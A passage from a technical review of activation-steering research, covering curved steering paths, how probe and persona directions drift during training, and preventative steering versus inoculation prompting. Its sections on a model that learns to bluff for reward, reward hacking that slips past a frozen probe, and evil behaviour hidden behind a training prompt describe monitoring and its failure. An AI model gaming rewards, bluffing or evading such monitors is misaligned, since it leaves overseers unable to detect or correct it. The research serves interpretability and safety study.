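| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

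The correlations compare the distance between two points in activation space with the distance between the matching points along the output curve, and they involve no steering. Distances along the activation curve track the output distances almost perfectly, except for months. Straight-line distances track them less closely, particularly for ages.

Energy measures how unnatural the outputs become during steering. At each point on the path, Wurgaft and colleagues found the closest distribution q on the output curve to the model's actual output p and calculated

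−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This is 0 if p and q are identical. If p is certain of Monday and q is split evenly between Monday and Thursday, it is 0.35. The sum of these values along the path was, on average, 2.8 times lower for manifold steering than for linear steering. Manifold steering moved probability from each answer to the next in order. Linear steering made it jump between answers that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of some paths an unrelated token became more likely than any of the answers.

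For the reverse test, the researchers started with a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. An optimiser began with the straight line and adjusted it until the model's outputs matched that path. The optimiser had no access to the activation curve, yet its line bent towards that curve. The table gives the fit between the two, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is the best evidence in the paper that the activation curve is related to how the last layers work. But outputs alone don't quite determine the path through the activations. On three of the four tasks, the researchers added a small penalty to stop the optimiser from drifting to unusually large activations as a shortcut.

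The energy result is less surprising than the reverse test. The activation spline passes exactly through the seven average activations, and the output spline through the seven average outputs. Manifold steering therefore passes through known good points along the way that linear steering misses. A chain of short straight steps, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, would pass through them too. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the spline only with the direct line, so their results don't separate the benefit of the curve from the benefit of knowing the order. This distinction matters because Gupta and colleagues found seven separate weekday states in the same model, with little evidence that the line between them is meaningful.

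The measure is also biased toward what the model already does. Developers often steer to get something the model would not normally produce, and in those cases low energy does not indicate success.

### Two dimensions, and a car

Their next task has a geometry that the model cannot have learned in training. They placed unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" on a 5 × 5 grid and took a random walk across it, writing down each word they landed on. After reading 2,048 of these words, Llama predicts that the next word will be one of the current word's neighbours on the grid, and its activations form a curved sheet. The researchers fitted a surface to this sheet, using the grid's rows and columns as coordinates. Distances along the surface correlated at 0.99 with output distances, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a 9 × 9 grid rolled into a cylinder, the correlations were 0.99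 and 0.81.

Steering along a row of the grid changed the column while hardly affecting the row, and the reverse held for steering along a column. This is useful for control because one attribute can change without disturbing another. Linear steering jumped between the two ends of the path here too.

The same paper reports measurements for the car in the valley from the first section. Distances along the activation curve correlate at 0.996 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances correlate at just 0.06, because the curve folds back and brings distant positions close together. These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The network produces images, not probabilities, so the researchers calculated a probability for each position from how close the activation was to points on the activation curve. Defining the outputs this way made the two curves almost certain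 to agree. The smooth and garbled images described earlier are better evidence, because the network's own decoder produced them.

### Was it the curve that helped?

The language-model comparison has a flaw that isn't visible in the energy figures. For manifold steering, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the 64 PCA components of the question's activation and left the rest unchanged. For linear steering, they replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation with an average, which removed anything specific to the question and may have caused some of the odd outputs.

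Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, ran both methods on the same four tasks with the same 64 components replaced. They also tested a method of their own that replaces the full activation. The energies are on a different scale from those above, so they are only comparable within the table:

| Method | Numbers replaced | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
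| Straight line | 64 | 0.1014 | 0.1116 | 0.0261 | 0.1882 |
| Spline through labelled averages | 64 | 0.1011 | 0.1152 | 0.0232 | 0.2076 |
| Learned metric | 4,096 | 0.0085 | 0.0456 | 0.0352 | 0.5308 |

When the two methods are compared on equal terms, the spline's advantage almost disappears. It is slightly better than the straight line for weekdays and letters and slightly worse for months and ages. However, neither method steered well in this experiment. On the weekday task, a day was the most likely next token at only 4 or 5 per cent of the points along the path, and the path ended on the intended day for 29 per cent of the pairs. Oozeer and colleagues used the chat version of the model and several phrasings of each question, which may explain the difference from the earlier results. Because both methods barely moved the model, these results are weak evidence about which path is better,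 but they do show that the 2.8-fold improvement is not yet robust.

Oozeer and colleagues' own method tries to remove the need for labels. Fitting a spline requires someone to sort activations by answer and decide whether the answers form a line or a loop. They instead trained a small network, an encoder, to convert each activation into a short list of numbers. Training pushed the distance between any two lists to match the difference between the model's outputs for those two activations. They only had to supply the possible answers, such as the names of the seven days. The encoder then stands in for the pullback metric and takes less compute, and an optimiser finds the shortest path by adjusting 50 points along it.

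The substitute was accurate on weekdays, where they checked it against the real pullback metric, computed by differentiating through the last layers of Llama. Paths from the substitute and from the real metric differed by an average of 0.2 per cent of the distance between their endpoints. With the encoder, the most likely token was a day at every point on the weekday paths, and 76 per cent of the paths ended on the right day.

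As the table shows, the learned paths were far more natural than the others for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages. On ages, they passed through only 14 per cent of the values in between, compared with 95 per cent for the spline, which has the order built in. The method reliably reaches its target, but it doesn't always follow the path through intermediate values that manifold steering is supposed to provide.

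It is also unclear how much the learned geometry contributed. When Oozeer and colleagues trained encoders on the 64 components instead of the full activation, none of the 22 versions they tried steered better than a straight line. They conclude that the improvement came from replacing the full activation and training on outputs. They leave for later a test of whether the path's shape also matters, which would require comparing the straight line and the spline in the same set-up with all 4,096 numbers replaced.

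### Moving one belief without another

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a side effect that a curved path avoids. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, or bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number resemble that bell curve, so it has in effect inferred the curve's mean and standard deviation, or spread. This is an unusually good test of steering because the researchers can check the whole output against a known answer.

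They kept the spread at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700. The average activations for these means lie on a curve. To steer a model that had inferred a mean of 300 towards 500, they subtracted the average activation for 300 from the average for 700 and added half the result to the model's activations. This straight path moved the predicted mean as intended, but had the off-target effect of increasing the spread well beyond 100. When they instead followed a curved path, a spline through the averages, the mean moved and the spread stayed close to 100.

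A linear probe could identify the mean from the activations with 87 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer, yet steering along the difference between two probes also widened the spread. Testing a probe on other means gave better warning of the problem. A probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from 350 became steadily less accurate on pairs of means further away, as one would expect if the direction for "higher mean" turns along the curve. A developer could run that check before steering.

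Sarfati and colleagues also built a path by blending neighbouring probes, but it held the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500. Steering along curves does not scale easily to several properties. They mapped one curve for the mean and another for the spread, then added the two to predict the activations for other combinations, but the predictions failed away from the point where the curves cross. Controlling both properties would require mapping the combinations directly, and the number of combinations multiplies with each new property.

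*Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, an independent reproduction from May 2026, reproduced the steering result but found problems with two of the geometric measurements. It failed to reproduce the reported accuracy with which one probe can be estimated from its neighbours, even with the original code. The original paper also reports that the probes need fewer dimensions at the last layer than at the layers before it. This drop disappeared when the same probes were trained with a different optimiser, so at least part of the measured geometry came from the fitting procedure rather than from Llama.

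### From numbers to traits

Developers mostly want to control traits such as honesty, which have no obvious order and show up across whole replies. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to traits by taking the difference of means in a larger space. With a polynomial of degree 2, an activation (a, b) gains extra coordinates based on a², ab and b². A straight step in this larger space becomes curved when mapped back to the original one. The researchers find the larger space's main directions with kernel PCA, which doesn't require writing out all the coordinates. In that space, they average the activations with the trait and those without it, shift the activation they want to steer along the difference between the two averages, and map the result back. Finally, they restore the part of the activation that the main directions missed.

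They compared it with linear steering on two small models. For the top four traits, the score is the percentage-point change in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the trait. For the bottom four, it is the change in another language model's rating of free-form replies, out of 100.

| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B: linear | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: linear |
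|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

On multiple-choice questions, Curveball wins seven of the eight comparisons, some by a wide margin. In free-form writing, which is closer to what developers need, it wins three, ties one and loses four, and on Llama it is far worse at producing rudeness or humour. The scores in the table measure only the trait, so a method could raise them while damaging fluency or general knowledge, as Yang and colleagues found for many linear methods.

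Raval and colleagues attribute Curveball's gains to curvature, and they showed this in artificial data. As they bent a surface more sharply, linear steering pushed points further off it and Curveball's advantage grew. For real activations, they rely on a distortion ratio, the distance along the learned surface divided by the straight-line distance. On the weekday circle, the ratio for Monday and Thursday would be 2.69 / 1.95 ≈ 1.38. But for the models, they computed the straight-line distance from compressed activations and the curved distance from uncompressed ones. If decompression simply stretched everything fivefold, the ratio would be 5 even in a perfectly flat space. Their high ratios are therefore weak evidence that the traits lie on curves.

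The results also suggest a way to predict which method will work. For three of the four multiple-choice traits, Curveball moved an activation further when the matching activation with the trait was further away (correlations of 0.38 to 0.54). For corrigibility, the only multiple-choice trait on which Curveball did worse than the alternative, the correlation was −0.42. For the four free-form traits it was between 0.00 and 0.14, which fits Curveball's mixed results on them. This test would take little effort to run before steering, but the researchers noticed the pattern after they had the results, and nobody knows yet whether it would predict the right method for a new trait.

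In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) come closest to mapping character as a whole. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 personas, such as a conflict-averse paediatrician, and asked each persona 40 questions. They averaged the activations to get one point per persona. They linked each point to its neighbours and measured distance along the links, so that the shortest route between two personas runs through others that the model can play. The resulting surface has 15 to 23 dimensions, compared with one dimension for the days of the week.

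They tested whether these distances predict behaviour. For each persona, they picked another that behaves similarly and one that behaves very differently, then checked whether the similar one was closer. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, straight-line distance scored 62.1 per cent and distance along the surface scored 68.2. A straight-line measure that gives more weight to rarely used directions scored 64.3, so about a third of the improvement was possible without following the curve. The comparisons were also easy, since the dissimilar persona had to be at least three times as far away in behaviour. Geometry therefore predicted behaviour before any steering took place, but only modestly.

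When Xu and colleagues steered a model from one persona to another, following the curved surface produced more coherent personas in between than a straight line did, mainly where the two routes differed most. Coherence here means how much 20 replies from the same point on the path resemble one another. This is a reasonable goal for a role-playing character, but a dishonest model could also be coherent in this sense. The experiment shows that curved paths can help with open-ended behaviour, but it does not show that a developer can change one trait without changing others.

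None of these experiments measures honesty, and Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and persuasion as open cases. The weekday method depends on conditions that such traits don't meet. The researchers knew the order of the days, could write questions about weekdays alone, and could read the answer from a single token. To apply the method to sycophancy, someone would first have to decide what the points on the curve represent.

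The language-model studies also compare curved paths with straight ones and other steering methods, but not with a well-written prompt, which beat most forms of steering on AxBench. They keep the model's weights fixed. To use the weekday spline during fine-tuning, a developer would need the seven averages to stay roughly in place, or would have to recompute them as the model changed.

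## Whether directions stay the same while a model trains

To use a direction during training, a developer first has to measure it on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one moment in the run. Each later training step changes the weights, so after a few thousand steps, a penalty on a direction that represented formality at the checkpoint may be acting on something else.

### Three ways for a direction to go out of date

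An imaginary model has two numbers per activation. Before training, the average activation is (0, 0) for informal texts and (2, 0) for formal texts. The difference of means is (2, 0), and a probe can detect formality by checking whether the first number is above 1. The later layers also use the first number, so adding (2, 0) to the model's activations makes its writing formal.

Training might rotate the direction. If the formal average moves to (0, 2) and the informal average stays at (0, 0), the old probe scores both at 0 and no longer separates them. A newly fitted probe would still separate them, using the second number. Researchers measure rotation with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, such as the old and new directions in this example.

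Training might also shift both averages along the old direction, for example to (3, 0) and (5, 0). Both then lie above the cut-off, so the old probe labels nearly every text formal and is right only about half the time. Formal texts still score higher than informal ones, so moving the cut-off to 4 restores the probe's accuracy. AUROC, a measure that ignores the cut-off, is the chance that a random formal text scores higher than a random informal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

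A direction can stop working for steering even if every activation stays the same. Suppose training changes only the later layers, which stop using the first number. The old probe is as accurate as before, but adding (2, 0) no longer affects the writing, which only a steering test would show.

### Persona directions through pretraining

The longest record of directions in a changing model comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) in each of 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens of training.

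A model at this stage doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a description of a character called Alex, either malicious or kind, and an unfinished sentence about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. A second language model scored the continuations for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept those that scored above 50 out of 100 on both and computed a difference of means. They set the steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation, because that length varies a lot early in training.

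The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Text from earlier checkpoints was too incoherent for the method, so the directions may have existed earlier. The evil vector reached its full effect almost at once, but the humour vector had little effect even at the end. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much effect as random vectors of the same length and vectors computed from shuffled labels, both of which did almost nothing.

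The directions turned a long way after that, mostly early in training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of about 73 degrees. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, which had since gone through fine-tuning on example replies, DPO and reinforcement learning, but vectors from later checkpoints worked better.

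A vector that matches the final direction this poorly may still work because the researchers added it at high strength. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.3 still has 30 per cent of its length along the final direction, and to make the chat model evil, the researchers added a vector 55 per cent as long as a typical activation. They chose new strengths for the chat model, so their results don't show that a previously chosen strength would still work.

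Some of the apparent rotation may come from changes in what the model writes rather than in how it represents evil. When the researchers elicited evil from the final base model using descriptions, dialogues and stories, the three resulting vectors had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, yet each could steer the model on the other kinds of prompt. The evil text also changed during pretraining, with sadism becoming more common, and this would change a vector computed from that text even if the model still represented each kind of evil the same way. A related problem affects probes that predict what a model is about to do. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained new probes at every checkpoint of a game-playing agent because the correct label for each square depended on the agent's behavior, which changed as it learned.

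In the chat model, the evil and sycophantic vectors produced less of their traits after DPO than before it, and reinforcement learning weakened them only a little further. The loss was greater in a second open model, Apertus-8B. Evil vectors extracted before it had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version, while the impolite and sycophantic ones mostly still worked. Yet the Apertus vectors had turned less than OLMo's over the available checkpoints, so a developer tracking cosine similarity would have had little warning of which vector was about to fail.

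### A frozen probe under reinforcement learning

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that earn more reward than the group's average. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO on school mathematics. The direction separating mathematics problems from trivia questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 between the two versions, with a low of 0.17 in the middle layers. A refitted probe still separated the mathematics problems from the trivia questions perfectly.

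The study used only 400 questions, and a classifier that looked only at which words appeared could sort them with 96 per cent accuracy. The probe may therefore be detecting mathematical vocabulary. Nabi also tested each direction only on the model version it came from, so we don't know whether the old direction would have failed on the new model.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) ran that test in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that asked whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. The model received reward for a checked demonstration that the statement doesn't follow, but also for claiming, without proof, that it does. When the unproved claim brought more reward on average, the model in most runs ended up making it for nearly every puzzle, which the researchers call bluffing.

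Before this training, they fitted a linear probe for whether the statement follows. It was 99 per cent accurate. They then froze it and applied it to the trained models, alongside a new probe fitted to each one. These are four of the runs:

| Run | Honest answers when the statement doesn't follow | Old probe, old cut-off | Old probe, AUROC | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward strongly favours bluffing | 0% | 50.8% | 0.916 | 97.5% |
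| Reward slightly favours bluffing, model partly honest | 35% | 87.1% | 0.999 | 98.3% |
| Reward slightly favours bluffing, honesty recovered | 85% | 95.0% | 0.999 | 98.3% |
| Reward strongly favours honesty | 100% | 99.2% | 1.000 | 99.6% |

Across the ten runs from this starting model that ended in bluffing, the old probe with its old cut-off was 51 to 73 per cent accurate, not far above guessing. Its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, and the refitted probes were 97.5 to 98.8 per cent accurate. Most of the old probe's errors came from a shift in its scores. Puzzles whose statement doesn't follow averaged between −18 and −9 in the honest models but between 2 and 13 in the bluffing models, which is above the cut-off of 0. Puzzles whose statement does follow averaged 22 to 27 in the bluffing models. A new cut-off between the two groups would correct most of the errors and need far fewer labelled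 puzzles than fitting a new weight for every number in the activation.

The old cut-off still worked in the honest models but failed in the bluffing ones, where a developer would most need it. A developer who validated the probe on a run that went well would have had no warning of this failure. Tracking the average score on a fixed set of puzzles with known answers might give a warning, since those scores changed along with the behaviour.

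The ranking got worse on harder puzzles, where the probe was only 90 per cent accurate to begin with. In the six runs on those puzzles that ended in bluffing, the probe's AUROC was 0.895 to 0.953. All of these puzzle results come from one 3-billion-parameter model and one token position, and the probe was not used in training.

### When training acts on the direction itself

Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used the direction in training in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained an image model to tell landbirds from waterbirds using pictures in which every landbird had a land background and every waterbird had a water background, so the model could do well by looking only at the background. They measured the background direction by showing the model 64 birds on both kinds of background.

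The direction representing the background barely moved during ordinary training. Adding a fixed penalty for relying on that direction caused the representation to move to a different one, which the penalty didn't cover. It moved because using the background still reduced the error on the main task. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps kept the penalty aligned with the representation, and accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 85 to 95 per cent.

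The effect was milder when the researchers penalised OLMo-3 7B for relying on a sycophancy direction during DPO. The old direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted probe still had a perfect AUROC. In a reinforcement learning experiment, they used a probe to discourage reward hacking, or collecting the reward without doing the task properly. When they let training lower the probe's score by adjusting the activations directly, the model hacked less, but the old probe became much worse at detecting hacking. A refitted linear probe could detect it again.

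Fitting a new linear probe doesn't always make a concept detectable again. In another bird experiment, Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, which removes linearly readable information, at a middle layer while the whole model trained. At that layer, the old direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. Because a probe can fail while the concept is still present, they distinguish five levels of monitoring: the old probe, a refitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe, a probe at another layer, and a separate model that examines the input or output.

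### The same behaviour, easier or harder to find

How a model learned a behaviour also affects how easily researchers can find it in the activations. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied model organisms, which are models deliberately given an odd behaviour to test researchers' tools. They made 61 from two models of about 1 billion parameters, using seven training methods. The harmless behaviours were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

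One of their tools was a direction, the average activation after training minus the average before. They steered the model by adding this direction to exaggerate whatever training had changed. Another tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Its answers led to the correct quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average, but only 10.8 per cent of the time for models that had learned the quirk during their original DPO stage instead of in separate fine-tuning afterwards. The quirks of these models were also among the hardest to identify by steering.

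The researchers then trained 96 more models on replies from the first set or from models prompted to show the quirk. Those trained on the first set's replies were about 2.5 times harder for the oracle to read than the originals. Shuffling the training data made little difference to the cake models, the only ones tested this way. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. The ranking of training methods often changed with the quirk or base model.

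Testing a tool on narrowly fine-tuned models can therefore make it look better than it is. A difference vector that exposes a quirk added by narrow fine-tuning may miss the same quirk when the model learned it during a broader stage of training. It is still unclear whether this holds for larger models and for behaviours such as deception.

### Reusing an SAE after fine-tuning

An SAE stores thousands or millions of directions, and training a new one for every version of a model takes a lot of compute. Researchers often train one on the base model, the version produced by pretraining, and reuse it after fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) depends on this reuse. It trained an SAE with about 2.1 million features on the base model of GPT-4o and used it to analyze later versions.

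The usual test of whether an SAE transfers is to replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. By this measure, SAEs seem to transfer well. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B increased prediction loss on ordinary web text by 0.863 for the base model and 0.886 for the chat version. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports a similar result on replies written by the 9-billion-parameter chat model, where the base SAE did almost as well as one trained on the chat model itself. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tests a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The base SAE transferred at every layer tested except the deepest.

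However, an SAE can score well on prediction loss and still miss features a developer cares about. *Gemma Scope* suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of existing features and adds some new ones for chat that matter little for predicting the next token. Refusal could be one of the behaviours that prediction loss misses. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that base and chat SAEs gave similar losses on a Gemma chat model, but the base SAE reconstructed the refusal direction less accurately. Its reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, compared with 0.98 for the chat SAE, which is an error of about 31 degrees instead of 11. The chat SAE was the base SAE trained further on conversations, which takes less compute than training a new one from scratch.

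### When to measure again

A steering direction from late in pretraining will often survive ordinary fine-tuning, but the developer should test its effect and strength on the new model, given the results for the evil vectors in Apertus. For monitoring reinforcement learning that doesn't use the probe, the old direction may still rank examples well, but the developer needs to reset its cut-off as the model's behaviour changes. Reusing the base model's SAE is reasonable for a general look at a fine-tuned model, but riskier for studying a behaviour that fine-tuning introduced.

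If the training objective includes a direction, that direction has to be measured again during the run. Fel and colleagues say the right interval depends on the learning rate and on how much the blocked concept could still reduce the error, so the 50-step interval that worked for birds is not a general rule. None of these experiments followed a curved manifold through training, and it is unknown how often a developer would have to refit one.

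Each new measurement needs correctly labelled examples. These are easy to get for logic puzzles but harder to get for deception, because a developer must already know when the new model is deceiving to label its activations.

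## Adding a concept direction during fine-tuning

In Goodfire's pirate example, a model learned both arithmetic and pirate speech from the same texts. Preventative steering aims to let the model learn the arithmetic without the pirate speech. The developer adds the direction for pirate speech to the model's activations during fine-tuning, then removes it afterwards. This seems counterintuitive because adding a trait's direction to a finished model usually strengthens the trait.

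### Why adding a trait can stop a model from learning it

The developer first computes a difference of means for the trait. For an "evil" direction, the two groups are the model's answers as an evil assistant and its answers as a helpful one. A judge model confirms that only the first group is evil. The developer then fine-tunes on the risky data while adding εv to each activation h at one layer, where v is the direction and ε is the strength. The direction stays fixed while the weights change. After training, the developer stops adding εv.

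A one-dimensional illustration shows why this can work. Let h be the amount of the trait that the model produces by itself, and suppose the training data contain an amount of 1. With the vector in place, the model produces h + ε, so its error is

loss = ½(h + ε − 1)²

Training moves h in whichever direction lowers the loss, with a push of 1 − h − ε. For a model that starts without the trait, at h = 0, this gives:

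| Strength ε | First push on h | Loss at the start | Final h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Without the vector, the model learns the trait in full. At a strength of 1, the vector supplies all of the trait needed to fit the data, so the model doesn't learn it. At a strength of 2, the vector supplies too much, and training pushes h to −1 to compensate. Once the developer removes the vector, the model has less of the trait than it had before training. The final value of h doesn't depend on its starting value. A model that already had the trait, at h = 1, would also end at −1 with a strength of 2, so the method might remove traits as well as prevent them.

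Each activation in a real model has thousands of numbers, and the model may be able to learn evil through many of them, so it isn't obvious that any of this applies there.

### Inoculation prompting needs no vector

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through written instructions. The developer asks for the unwanted behaviour in every training prompt and leaves the request out when the model is in use. Anthropic gives the example of a coding model whose training data contain solutions that cheat on tests. The developer adds an instruction to cheat to each training prompt, so that cheating is what the model was instructed to do.

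In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), all the training replies were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." was added during training, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. The usual explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the weights less to produce it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives formulas for this "explaining away" and extends it to DPO.

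Inoculation prompting doesn't require access to activations. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Preventative steering is therefore worth using only if it has some advantage over adding a sentence to the prompt.

### The two methods at matched strength

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison so far in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious replies, such as advice on breaking down someone's mental resistance. They asked each trained model 20 questions, ten times each, and had a judge model rate how evil each answer was from 0 to 100.

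The methods are hard to compare fairly because each has its own strength setting. For preventative steering, the setting is ε. For inoculation prompting, Grant and colleagues varied the size of a pool of different prompts, drawing one at random for each training example. The defence is strongest with a single fixed prompt and weakens as the pool grows.

They matched preventative steering and inoculation prompting by how much each suppressed a harmless trait. They rewrote every malicious reply in capital letters, reasoning that a defence aimed only at evil should still let the model learn to write in capitals. Training without a defence produced 99.4 per cent capitals. They used three inoculation prompts, the smallest number that preserved at least half of this, and a steering strength of 2, which came closest to the same result. On the questions used for this matching, the evil score was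 91.9 without a defence, 37.5 with steering and 31.5 with inoculation prompting, but the share of capitals also fell, to 50.8 per cent with steering and 54.8 per cent with inoculation prompting.

A second set of questions shows the trade-off at other strengths:

| Training | Evil score | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Inoculation, 1 prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Inoculation, 3 prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
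| Inoculation, 5 prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Inoculation, 10 prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, ε = 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, ε = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

Neither method comes close to removing the evil behavior while keeping the capitals. Steering has the better trade-off for a developer who wants to keep most of the capitals. At a strength of 1, it preserved about as many as ten prompts did, and its evil score was 20 points lower.

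That advantage may come from the training recipe, though. When Grant and colleagues repeated the Spanish experiment with their own recipe, the Spanish instruction also blocked the capitals. With the original recipe and translated answers, capitals remained at 98 per cent and the Spanish disappeared. Much of the difference came from which tokens counted towards the loss. Their recipe trains the model to predict the prompts as well as the replies, and counting only the replies raised the capitals from 35 to 92 per cent. On the malicious data in capitals, a single evil prompt with the original recipe left 10 per cent of the evil and 39 per cent of the capitals, and no steering strength in the table matches that combination. Grant and colleagues tried the original recipe only with prompts, so it might have improved preventative steering as well.

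### Does the direction matter?

A defence could work simply as a cue, if the model learns to be evil only when an unusual signal is present and so stops appearing evil in tests once the signal is removed. Any signal would then work. Grant and colleagues checked this with other vectors of the same length. A random vector left 98 per cent of the undefended evil score and a sycophancy vector left 95 per cent, so the content of the vector matters for preventative steering. Random sentences and neutral instructions were just as ineffective when used as prompts. Sycophancy prompts left 66 per cent on average, though individual ones gave evil scores from 12.1 to 84.0.

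Cues still affect how evil the models' responses are. All of these models were trained and tested with the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). Under a different one, the evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 for the steered model and from 31.6 to 1.2 for the inoculated model, but by 6.7 points for the undefended model. Most of the defended models' remaining evil behavior depended on the training prompt, so a developer who tests under a different prompt could miss it.

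The methods differed most clearly on models that were already evil. Grant and colleagues took a model with an evil score of 91.7 and trained it further on the same malicious data. Compared with undefended training, preventative steering lowered the score by 61 points at a strength of 2 and by 88.4 points at a strength of 9. Inoculation prompting lowered it by at most 1.6 points, however many prompts they used. With a milder starting model that scored 34.3, a single fixed prompt brought the score down to 25.5 on average, and steering brought it down to 2.1. At every strength they tested on both the evil model and a fresh one, steering removed nearly as many points from the evil model as it prevented in the fresh one, with a gap of at most 2.8. This is the result expected from the one-dimensional example, in which the final h depends on ε and not on the starting point.

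### What happens to the gradient

Grant and colleagues then looked for the push itself. For each token in a training reply, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and measured

C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

The minus sign makes C positive when training would strengthen the trait and negative when it would weaken it. Before fine-tuning, C averaged 0.0122 on the malicious data. Adding the evil vector changed it to −0.0214, while inoculation prompts brought it to 0.0023, close to zero. These three values correspond to the pushes of +1, −1 and 0 in the example. They are small because most of the gradient points in other directions. Adding a random vector made training push against that vector but left the push towards evil in place.

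Other measurements also fit the example. Steered training moved the model's own activations 7.0 units away from evil, whereas undefended training moved them 5.7 units towards it. During the steered run, C shrank from −0.0226 to −0.0040 as the model adjusted to the vector, but the push towards evil measured without the vector grew from 0.0122 to 0.0308. Similarly, in the example, removing the vector from a model at h = −1 leaves a push of +2. If a developer removed the vector and kept training on the same data, the trait might therefore return quickly, although nobody has reported that test.

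The loss also behaves as in the example, which counts against the idea that preventative steering works by explaining away. The loss was lowest at a strength of about 0.75, close to where C changed sign. These points must roughly coincide because, by the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to ε is the sum of ∂L/∂h · v over all tokens. At a strength of 2, the malicious replies were harder to predict than without the vector (a loss of 3.97 against 3.70), and the defence kept improving as the loss rose. Inoculation prompts lowered the loss to 3.36. They seem to work by making the trait unsurprising, whereas a strong vector works by overshooting.

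To find out whether the push causes the learning, Grant and colleagues altered it directly. As the gradient passed back through each layer, they forced its component along the evil vector to point away from evil or towards it, or else deleted it. These runs lasted one pass through the data instead of three, so the scores differ from those above:

| Defence | Gradient unaltered | Forced away from evil | Forced towards evil | Component deleted |
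|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Preventative steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the component away from evil almost eliminated the trait. Forcing it towards evil made the model evil even on ordinary training data (97.7), though its replies became much less coherent. Doing the same along a random direction changed almost nothing. The sign of this one component can therefore determine whether the model learns the trait.

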